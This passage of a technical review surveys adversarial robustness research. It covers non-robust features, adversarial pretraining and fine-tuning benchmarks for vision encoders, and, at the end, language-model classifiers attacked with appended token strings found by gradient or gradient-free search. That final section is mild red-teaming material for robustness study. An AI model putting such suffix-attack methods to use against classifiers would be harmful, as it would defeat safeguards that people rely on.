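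The proof assumes that all tasks share the same strengths and variances, which may not be true of real tasks. The paper's experiments with photographs relax this assumption. They test six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class tasks whose classes did not appear in pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop small enough that it could be variation between the five runs. As in Salman and colleagues' work, the pretraining used labels.

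## Are the features that adversarial examples exploit useful outside supervised learning?

Adversarial pretraining teaches an encoder to ignore non-robust features, and how much this harms the encoder depends on how useful those features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that non-robust features are real patterns in the data, which classifiers learn because they help to predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same patterns help models trained without labels, found that they mostly don't, and concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

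### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. Labels $y$ are 1 or −1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if its correlation with them, meaning the average of the product over the data, is at least $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x)\,y\,] \ge \rho$$

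It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation that the threat model $\Delta(x)$ allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} f(x+\delta)\,y\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some clearly positive $\rho$ but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$, because under attack it points to the wrong class on average. In the earlier example with one strong feature and fifty weak ones, the attack lowers each weak feature's score from 0.45 to −0.22 and the strong feature's score from 0.86 to 0.73.

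Neither formula mentions a training method. Usefulness in this sense is a relation between a feature, a label and a source of data.

The definition also counts some features as useful and non-robust even though all their information about the label comes from a robust feature. One example is the sum of a robust feature and a useless one that an attacker can shift a long way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019). They reply that classifiers trained on such combinations would not have generalised in their experiments, whereas the classifiers they trained did generalise.

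### Using a network to filter a dataset

Nobody can delete features from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter. They took an adversarially trained classifier and kept its encoder $g$. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

Suppose $x$ shows a horse and the randomly chosen starting image shows a truck. Gradient descent alters the truck image until the encoder's features for it match those for the horse image, and the new image gets the label "horse". Any feature that the encoder doesn't use should stay as it was in the truck image. Because the starting image was chosen at random, those features can't help predict the label.

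Doing this with a robust encoder gives the robust dataset, whose images resemble the originals. An ordinary encoder gives the non-robust dataset, whose images mostly still look like the starting image. Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on both datasets without any attack and tested them on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. The attack was PGD with a limit on the total size of the change, the same kind of limit that Salman and colleagues used. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

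| Training data and method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The third row shows that a network can become fairly robust without training on attacked images if its training data contain mainly features that a robust network uses. It is still much less robust than an adversarially trained network, especially at the larger limit.

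The non-robust dataset also contains robust features, because the filter keeps whatever features the encoder uses and an ordinary encoder uses both kinds. The 87.68% accuracy therefore does not show that non-robust features are sufficient alone. The result also depends on the starting image. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise, clean accuracy fell to 45.60% for the non-robust dataset but hardly changed for the robust one, at 84.10%.

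### Relabelled adversarial examples

To isolate the non-robust features, they built a dataset in a different way. They perturbed each training image by a total of at most 0.5 until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled.

In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always moved to the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so they labelled every frog "horse" and every horse "ship". A classifier trained on this second version will call an ordinary photograph of a horse a "ship" if it relies on visible shape, because the training images that looked like horses had that label. It will correctly answer "horse" only if it learned to associate that label with the faint patterns that the attack added to make frogs register as horses, and if those patterns also occur in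 natural photographs of horses.

With fixed relabelling, the classifier was right on 43.7% of the natural test images and gave the answer suggested by the visible shape on 16.2%. With random relabelling, it was right on 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with fixed relabelling and 87.9% with random relabelling, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training on the original images.

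A control experiment supports this reading. When the perturbations came from a robust network, which small changes can't easily fool, the classifier trained on the fixed relabelling classified only 5.8% of test images correctly and followed the visible shape on 65.5%.

The score for random relabelling probably overstates how useful these features are. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations may contain faint traces of robust features from the new class, and calculated that robust features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Guessing among about ten classes would give around 10%. Fixed relabelling is less open to this objection, because these traces would have to outweigh the full-strength visible features, which point to the wrong answer.

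Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and that a new classifier cannot learn from, so some adversarial examples are quirks of a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that useful non-robust features exist and will keep making models vulnerable unless training discourages their use. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said the published comments had refined their understanding of adversarial examples.

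### The same datasets without labels in pretraining

Li and colleagues object to calling a feature "useful" just because it helps a classifier. If an attacker stamps a meaningless pattern on every training image of one class, a classifier will learn the pattern, so success at classification doesn't prove that a feature captures anything about the objects. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods.

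They built robust and non-robust datasets from supervised networks, following Ilyas and colleagues, and trained four kinds of model on each: a supervised classifier, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder and a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from images. They then fitted a linear classifier to each model's frozen features, using the same dataset, and tested it on natural images.

Here a feature is no longer a function that outputs a number. It is a filter $g$ that turns an image into another image, such as one that keeps only the robust content. Writing $U$ for accuracy after linear probing, $T$ for a training method and $\mathcal{D}$ for the natural data, the relative usefulness of a filter is

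$$RU(g,\mathcal{D},T) = \frac{U(g,\mathcal{D},T)}{U(\mathcal{D},T)}$$

If a method scores 80% when trained on natural images and 40% when trained on filtered ones, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio prevents a method that does badly even on natural images from dominating the comparison. The overall score is the worst case across the methods, $\min_T RU(g,\mathcal{D},T)$. Li and colleagues obtained these ratios on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

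| Dataset and features kept | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.691 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.074 |

The worst cases the paper reports for Tiny-ImageNet, 0.672 and 0.134, do not match the lowest entries in their rows. Whichever values are correct, the robust dataset works for all four methods, and on CIFAR-10 the non-robust dataset works well only for supervised training.

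Ratios of 0.307 and 0.433 are still better than guessing. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a contrastive encoder classified 78.51% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. If the encoder used for the table was equally accurate, a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%, or a ratio of 0.13.

### An uneven comparison

Li and colleagues did not limit how far the robust images could move from their starting images, but they kept the non-robust images within a total change of 0.5, or about 2/255 per pixel value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. The non-robust dataset therefore consists of normal-looking photographs whose labels have nothing to do with what they show, much like the relabelled adversarial examples.

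This comparison puts the self-supervised methods at a disadvantage that has little to do with the quality of their features. SimCLR pretrains without labels, so it learns from what the photographs show. The linear classifier must then predict labels that depend only on the tiny perturbations, which it can do only if the frozen encoder happened to preserve them. Pretraining doesn't reward the encoder for preserving them. SimCLR's distortions may even erase them, and reconstructing differences of 2/255 barely reduces a masked autoencoder's loss. The supervised network has the labels throughout, so its whole encoder can adapt to detect the perturbations.

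In the robust dataset, each label matches the visible content, so the problem doesn't arise. Some of the gap between the two datasets may reflect this difference in construction. The low ratios show that the self-supervised encoders failed to make the perturbations available to a linear classifier, but the supervised ratio of 0.914 suggests that the perturbations still carried a good deal of information about natural images.

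The four models also differ in architecture. On CIFAR-10, the supervised and contrastive models used a ResNet-18, the masked autoencoder a small transformer, and the diffusion model a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs an image. Only the comparison between supervised and contrastive training keeps the architecture fixed. Li and colleagues used common default settings and did not tune them for the new datasets.

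### Features distilled from self-supervised models

All the features tested so far came from supervised networks, so it would not be surprising if they suited supervised training best. To check this, Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from each of the three self-supervised models and trained all four kinds of model on them.

They had to adapt the construction to each pretraining task. With the contrastive model, they altered a starting image until its vector matched the target photograph's. With the masked autoencoder, they altered it until the network reconstructed the target from the masked version. With the diffusion model, they altered it until the noise predicted by the network equalled the difference between the target and the altered image. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for starting images of random noise.

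| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
| Masked autoencoder | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
| Diffusion model | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |

Each source's features did best with that source's own method, and Li and colleagues take this to confirm that non-robust features do not transfer between methods. The evidence is weak for the masked autoencoder, whose features scored 22.19% with its own method and 21.65% with contrastive training. Neither score is high, and the difference between them is within sampling error.

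The contrastive row is more informative and complicates the paper's conclusion. Non-robust features from a contrastive model gave 60.02% accuracy after contrastive training without labels. This is about 0.76 of the 78.51% obtained from natural images, close to the ratio of 0.79 that contrastive training achieved on the robust dataset. Starting from photographs lowered accuracy to 41.80%, still about four times chance.

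Non-robust features can be useful outside supervised learning. The features that contrastive training can use mostly differ from those that supervised training can use, since the supervised network reached only 18.71% on the contrastive features, or 22.18% when the starting images were photographs.

### How robust is the robust dataset?

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to challenge the finding that ordinary training on the robust dataset gives a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues had tested their classifier with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second type of attack, and the accuracy at the smaller limit fell by at most 2 points.

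Li and colleagues' figures for supervised training changed considerably between versions of their paper. In an earlier version, robust accuracy at a total limit of 0.5 was 3.65% under AutoAttack and 15.71% under PGD, and they suggested that PGD had badly overestimated the robustness. The revised version gives 18.93% under AutoAttack. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, the AutoAttack score rose from 0.54% to 12.37%, only about 2 points below the PGD score of 14.35%.

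The revised 18.93% is within 3 points of the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported under PGD at the same limit, although the networks differ. The stronger attack therefore hardly changes the original result for supervised training. Both figures show modest robustness at that limit, well above the 0% from ordinary training on natural images and well below the 70.90% from adversarial training.

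Data augmentation, meaning random changes to the images during training, explains part of the disagreement about these datasets. At the total limit of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 8.24% without augmentation and 19.49% with random flips and crops. Clean accuracy rose less, from 77.82% to 81.79%. Li and colleagues note that another group, which had concluded that the robust dataset was not robust, used no augmentation.

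The self-supervised results are much worse. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, which can change each pixel value by at most 4/255, for robust datasets filtered through networks that resist this kind of perturbation.

| Pretraining data | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.22 | 2.33 | 3.41 | 0.00 |
| Robust dataset from a supervised model | 0.23 | 2.73 | 2.54 | 3.52 |
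| Robust dataset from a contrastive model | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 2.21 |

The supervised entry of 3.52% may be out of date. It is the same in both versions, although the revision raised the AutoAttack score for the same kind of dataset from 5.03% to 14.14% at the total limit of 0.5. None of the nine self-supervised scores exceeds 3.5%, and filtering the data barely changed them.

Robust features in the data are therefore not enough to make a self-supervised encoder robust. Ilyas and colleagues' filter removes the features that a robust supervised network ignores, but an encoder trained on a new task can learn other features that the filter left in or introduced. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data. Their results are consistent with this, but an imperfect filter could also explain them.

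### Attacks across training methods

If two networks rely on the same non-robust features, a perturbation that flips those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on adversarial examples computed for a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the relabelled dataset.

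Li and colleagues extended the comparison to training methods. They attached a linear classifier to each encoder, used its classification loss to perturb images, and tested the other models on the perturbed images. Attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3), but poorly between supervised and contrastive models, even when both used a ResNet-50.

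How separate the methods look also depends on the attack. In another test, Li and colleagues computed perturbations from the contrastive loss and measured how much these perturbations harmed classification.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.51 |
| Contrastive loss, with SimCLR's distortions and extra layers | 70.31 |
| Contrastive loss, without either | 59.76 |
| Moves the features as far as possible from their original values | 33.20 |
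| Classification loss | 0.78 |

The usual contrastive attack did little damage. The attack that simply moves the features, which also uses no labels, did more than half as much damage as the direct attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

### Does low transfer make a feature unreal?

Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts weak transfer if different training methods learn different non-robust features. Li and colleagues' account also predicts weak transfer, so finding it can't show which account is right.

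The comparison with a stamped pattern is weaker than it looks, because an attacker adds such a pattern to the training data and it does not occur in unaltered photographs. The classifiers trained on relabelled adversarial examples correctly classified unaltered natural images. The features they learned must therefore have occurred in those images and correlated with the correct labels, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature requires.

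The worst-case rule requires much more than this. It takes the minimum score over a set of methods, so adding a method can lower the score but never raise it. On CIFAR-10, removing the masked autoencoder would raise the non-robust score from 0.307 to 0.433, and keeping only supervised training would raise it to 0.914. A feature may also score low because a method was designed to discard it. If a bird's colour identifies its species, colour is a real feature, but an encoder that learned to ignore colour from SimCLR's colour distortions would still score badly on it.

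The rule is reasonable for the narrower purpose of choosing data for an encoder that must work with any pretraining method. The worst case matters for that purpose, and the robust dataset is the safer choice by that standard. Li and colleagues' results refute the idea that the brittle features of supervised networks are general-purpose, but Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that. They attributed vulnerability to "the dominant supervised learning paradigm", in which a classifier uses whatever raises its accuracy.

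Li and colleagues also appeal to intuition, since non-robust features look like noise to people. For Ilyas and colleagues, this reflects the fact that people choose which changes count as small. They illustrate it with two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. If an attacker pays a price $C$ for the size of a perturbation, the attack raises the loss of the ordinary model by

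$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

With two features of variance 1 each and $C = 20$, the increase is 0.22. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but the increase is 3.05. The feature with variance 0.1 can be an excellent predictor of the class, but it is easy to attack because a change that is small by the attacker's measure is large compared with the feature's natural variation.

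Later work has added evidence to both sides of the argument. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained models only on non-robust features and obtained accuracies well above chance on five medical image tasks, so the supervised result is not limited to everyday photographs. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, found that such features are not always useful to small models that must recognise a single class.

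A related prediction is that encoders trained without labels should have less of the weakness that Ilyas and colleagues trace to supervised learning. In *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) found that contrastive features resist perturbations better than supervised ones. This advantage has no practical value against an attack as strong as that of Li and colleagues, which left their contrastive encoder with 0.22% accuracy and their supervised network with none. Contrastive training without an attack leaves an encoder with many non-robust features. A second encoder reached 60.02% by learning from them, which suggests that they also help with the contrastive task.

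## Does adversarial fine-tuning protect against attacks and tasks it did not include?

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from networks tested on the same kind of perturbation they were fine-tuned on. A real attacker can choose another kind, and people also use encoders for tasks other than classification, such as outlining objects or estimating distances. If adversarial fine-tuning produces generally robust features, some of the protection should carry over to these other attacks and tasks.

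### One training attack and five tests

The broadest evidence on images comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained backbones (encoders) on each of six datasets of 1,020 to 6,922 training images. The datasets cover flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, assorted objects and satellite pictures of land use. Training each backbone on each dataset with two loss functions and three procedures (full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs) produced 1,440 networks.

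Every network was trained against an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 4/255, then tested under the benchmark's five conditions: clean images, the same attack, two new attacks and everyday image damage. One new attack limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 2, and the other limits the sum of the absolute changes to 75. The paper describes all five conditions as unseen, but only the two new attacks and the everyday damage test whether protection extends to attacks or damage not used in training.

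The three attack limits allow very different changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which here run from 0 to 1. When the limit is 75 on the sum of all changes, an attacker can switch 75 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The training attack can change every value, but each by at most 0.016, for a total of about 2,360. A network that resists one of these attacks may therefore fail against the other.

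After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, networks that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The absolute rank correlation between pairs of tests averaged about 0.8. Accuracy on clean images correlated most strongly with accuracy on damaged images and most weakly with accuracy under the attack with the summed limit.

These correlations don't show that adversarial fine-tuning protects against new perturbations, because some backbones may be better at everything. The benchmark can show which backbones and losses do best on unseen perturbations, but it has no networks fine-tuned only on clean data, so it can't show how much of that accuracy comes from adversarial fine-tuning.

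The attacks may also have been weaker than usual. AutoAttack normally counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four of its attacks. The benchmark's researchers appear to have used only one attack per image, rotating through the four, which would raise the robust accuracies.

### The TRADES loss

One of the two losses is classic adversarial training, which trains only on the perturbed image, as Mądry and colleagues did. The other is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It trains on the clean image and separately penalises any change in the prediction under attack:

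$$L_{\text{TRADES}}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and $f(x')$ is the list for the perturbed one. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two lists are and is zero when they match. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy. It is fixed at 1 in the benchmark because classic adversarial training has no such setting to tune.

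Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed image. Classic adversarial training has a loss of $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. TRADES has a loss of 0.11 for the clean image plus a KL term of 0.23 for the change in prediction, or about 0.33. If the network instead gives the right class a probability of 0.3 on both images, the KL term is zero because the prediction is stable, even though it is wrong. The KL term needs no label, and neither does the term in DeACL's loss that keeps features stable under attack.

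TRADES did better overall than classic adversarial training, and its advantage grew with the size of the network. The advantage was largest for convolutional networks and hybrids (which combine convolution with attention), and small for purely attention-based networks. For the best backbone, accuracy averaged over the six datasets and five tests was 66.0% with TRADES and 53.3% with classic adversarial training. This may be partly because two of the five tests involve no attack, and only TRADES trains on clean images.

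The paper also recommends fine-tuning an adversarially pretrained backbone with a different loss from the one used in pretraining, because networks that switched came first on five of the six datasets. But all five of these backbones had classic adversarial pretraining, so switching always meant using TRADES, which did better in general. The result is also less unusual than the reported p-value of 0.041 suggests. If both losses were equally likely to win on each dataset, the chance that a loss chosen in advance would win on at least five of the six is 0.11.

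### Which pretraining did best

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best backbone was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network pretrained with labels on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. The 66.0% above comes from this network. A convolutional network also came first on each of the six datasets. On the assorted objects and the satellite pictures, the best network was more than 80% accurate on all five tests.

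The other two procedures did far worse. The best average accuracy was 25.8% after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning and 30.4% after linear probing. The paper says the best score after 50 epochs was 61% higher than after 5, but it was about 2.6 times as high. The 5-epoch score was 61% lower than the 50-epoch score.

Adversarially pretrained backbones ranked highest with less fine-tuning. They took the first four places after 5 epochs and the first eight after linear probing, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The paper calls robust pretraining the clear winner when resources are limited.

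That conclusion depends on how one adds up the results. The paper's main ranking uses the Borda count, which ranks all 80 combinations of backbone and loss on each test and dataset, then adds up the points for each rank, ignoring the size of the differences. After linear probing, the small network EfficientNet-B0 came tenth with TRADES, although its average accuracy was 1.8%, which is what a network would score by giving the same answer for every image. Attacks can't change the answer of a network like that, so it can outrank a useful classifier whose accuracy drops to 0% under attack.

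The results differ for average accuracy. The table compares backbones given ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet to adversarially pretrained backbones of the same architecture. Each entry gives average accuracy in per cent after ordinary pretraining, then after adversarial pretraining, using whichever loss did better.

| Architecture | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Linear probing, 50 epochs |
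|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 / 39.3 | 10.9 / 22.0 | 11.6 / 20.6 |
| DeiT-S | 28.0 / 44.0 | 18.0 / 12.7 | 9.9 / 30.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 / 49.0 | 18.4 / 25.8 | 14.6 / 25.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 / 55.4 | 21.4 / 11.2 | 18.7 / 11.3 |
| ViT-B | 41.7 / 30.9 | 13.9 / 9.5 | 14.5 / 5.8 |

Adversarial pretraining had no consistent advantage by this measure, even with linear probing or short fine-tuning. With linear probing, it was 9 to 20 points ahead for the three medium-sized networks (the first three rows) but 7 to 9 points behind for the two large ones. With 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, it was ahead for only two of the five networks.

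The results for the large networks are surprising, because Hua and colleagues found that an adversarially pretrained ViT far outperformed an ordinary one in adversarial linear probing. The results may differ because Hua and colleagues measured only robust accuracy, while these averages include clean and damaged images, on which ordinary pretraining does better. The large networks could also have had worse settings, because the benchmark allowed 140 minutes to choose them for each combination, whatever the network's size, so slower networks had fewer trials.

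More pretraining data helped ConvNeXt-B far more than adversarial pretraining did. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, making its ImageNet pretraining adversarial raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, while pretraining on ImageNet-22k instead of ImageNet raised it by 11.2 points. The same architecture reached 64.7% when pretrained like CLIP, by matching images with their captions. The most accurate network overall was pretrained with labels, but it scored only 1.3 points higher than a network pretrained without them.

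### Few self-supervised backbones, and none convolutional

Only four of the 40 backbones had self-supervised pretraining on images alone. Three, the masked autoencoder (MAE) and two sizes of EVA-02, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, while DINO learned by matching views of the same image. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent with the better loss, and that of a ViT-B pretrained on labelled images.

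| Backbone | Pretraining images | Full, 50 epochs | Full, 5 epochs | Linear, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, base | ImageNet-22k | 58.7 | 19.2 | 27.0 |
| EVA-02, tiny | ImageNet-22k | 27.9 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| MAE, ViT-B | ImageNet | 36.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| DINO, ViT-B | ImageNet | 22.1 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| With labels, ViT-B | ImageNet | 41.7 | 13.9 | 14.5 |

MAE, DINO and the supervised network share an architecture and pretraining images, and the supervised network did best of the three under every procedure. But EVA-02, a larger self-supervised model, came sixth in the Borda ranking after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. After linear probing, it had the second-highest average accuracy of all 80 combinations, behind an adversarially pretrained DeiT-S. Self-supervised backbones therefore range from near the top to near the bottom, and four are too few to explain why.

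All four also use attention, and attention-based networks did worse than convolutional ones in this benchmark even when pretrained with labels. Supervised convolutional backbones may therefore have done better because of the convolutions, the labels or the larger pretraining sets. Separating these effects would require testing a ConvNeXt with self-supervised pretraining on the same images.

### From classification to segmentation and depth

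All of these networks classify whole images. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* also covers semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a class, and depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance from the camera. Its researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DINO encoder on ImageNet for 100 epochs with DeACL's objective. They then froze the encoder and trained one linear layer for each task on clean images, so the protection had to come from a single round of adversarial fine-tuning that involved none of the tasks.

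The experiments used two kinds of attack. The embedding attack, like one of Li and colleagues' attacks, moves the encoder's features as far as possible, regardless of the task. The task attack raises the loss of the finished model, so it differs between classification, segmentation and depth estimation. In the table, each arrow goes from the original encoder's result to the adversarially fine-tuned encoder's result. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover and averaged over the classes, so 1 is perfect.

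| Task and dataset | Clean images | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Classification accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.03 |
| Classification accuracy, STL-10 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.23 |
| Segmentation score, ADE20k (varied scenes) | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
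| Segmentation score, CityScapes (streets) | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Segmentation score, PASCAL VOC (objects) | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth v2 (lower is better) | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Protection against the embedding attack carried over to all three tasks. On CityScapes, the fine-tuned encoder scored 0.31 under this attack, compared with 0.36 on clean images. But the task attacks did almost as much damage as before, and STL-10 was the only clear exception. Fine-tuning also lowered clean performance on every dataset, by a fifth on CityScapes.

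The two attacks can give such different results because the embedding attack moves the features as far as it can, whether or not this harms the task. For example, suppose an encoder has two features, and an attacker can move feature A by 0.5 or feature B by 0.3. The linear layer uses only B, and a change of 0.2 in B flips its answer. The embedding attack moves A, which leaves the answer unchanged, while the task attack moves B and flips it. DeACL trains against attacks of the embedding kind, so it may suppress the largest movements and still leave smaller ones that matter to a particular task.

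These results are much worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose DeACL encoder reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The researchers attribute the gap to the change of dataset, since Zhang and colleagues pretrained, fine-tuned and tested on CIFAR-10 alone. The STL-10 result supports this explanation, because its images come from ImageNet, which the encoder had seen during adversarial fine-tuning.

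Another possible cause is that the encoder was fine-tuned with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value but attacked with a limit of 8/255. Some of the failure may therefore come from the larger attack rather than the new task. Repeating the task attacks at 4/255 would help to separate the two explanations. The study also fine-tuned only one encoder, so another encoder or adversarial method could do better.

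Longer fine-tuning is unlikely to help. Resistance to the embedding attack rose for about the first 10 of the 100 epochs and then levelled off, while resistance to the task attacks hardly changed, except on STL-10. Using the newer DINOv2 encoder did not help either. It did better than DINO on clean images in all three tasks but was just as vulnerable to the task attacks. The depth error of its base-sized version rose from 0.46 on clean images to 2.74 under attack, while DINO's error under attack was 1.79.

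### Does an encoder's ranking carry over to other tasks?

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* used no adversarial fine-tuning, but it shows whether the encoders that are most robust in classification are also the most robust in other tasks. It added a segmentation network and an object detector to the same eight frozen encoders it had tested on ImageNet, and trained these additions on clean images.

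| Task, frozen encoders | Range of clean scores | Range of scores under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (accuracy) | 68.9–76.1 | 32.1–40.5 | 46–57% |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (overlap score × 100) | 74.2–77.9 | 16.5–20.5 | 73–78% |
| Detecting people, INRIA Person (average precision) | 86.1–88.4 | 13.1–22.0 | 75–85% |

The study finds no strong correlation between robustness on ImageNet and robustness in segmentation. On PASCAL VOC, the correlation between relative losses on the two tasks, calculated from the study's scores, is about 0.6, but with only eight encoders there could be anything from no relationship to a strong one. For detecting people, the correlation is about −0.2. MoCo v3, the most robust encoder on ImageNet, lost 79% of its detection score, the same as the encoder trained on labels. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which were almost equally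 robust on ImageNet, lost 75% and 84%.

The researchers suggest that the attacks exploit the added segmentation network rather than the encoder, since all eight encoders had similar losses. But a strong enough attack would also produce similar losses, because ruining every model hides any differences between the encoders. In detection, the results also depended on the dataset and on whether the encoder was frozen. On COCO, a larger set of everyday scenes, the encoder trained on labels lost the most (67%) and Barlow Twins the least (50%). When training also updated the encoder, the one trained on labels lost 89% in detecting people, compared with 72% for SwAV.

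*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* proposes training encoders against several kinds of perturbation at once, and possibly fine-tuning them adversarially for each intended task. That might work, but users would have to repeat the compute-intensive training for every task.

### Language models before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, made the comparison missing from the image benchmark by testing the same language models after clean fine-tuning and again after adversarial fine-tuning. They used two families of models pretrained to predict the next token, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, which let the researchers compare many sizes. As classifiers, these models have from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion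 parameters. The Qwen2.5 models they used have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were pretrained on far more data.

They replaced each model's output layer with a classifier and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of one task. There were six tasks:

- recognising spam emails;
- deciding whether a film review is positive;
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations;
- choosing the less harmful of two conversations;
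- checking whether two passwords match;
- deciding which of two words is longer.

An attacker could add a short string of tokens to the text but could not change the text itself. The right answer should therefore stay the same, and Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on samples from the four tasks where the construction didn't guarantee it. One attack tried random strings, another searched for a harmful string with the help of the model's gradients, and another searched without gradients. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turned into errors. Robust accuracy is then

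$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

so a classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 76%. This measure keeps a model's weakness under attack separate from its errors on ordinary text.

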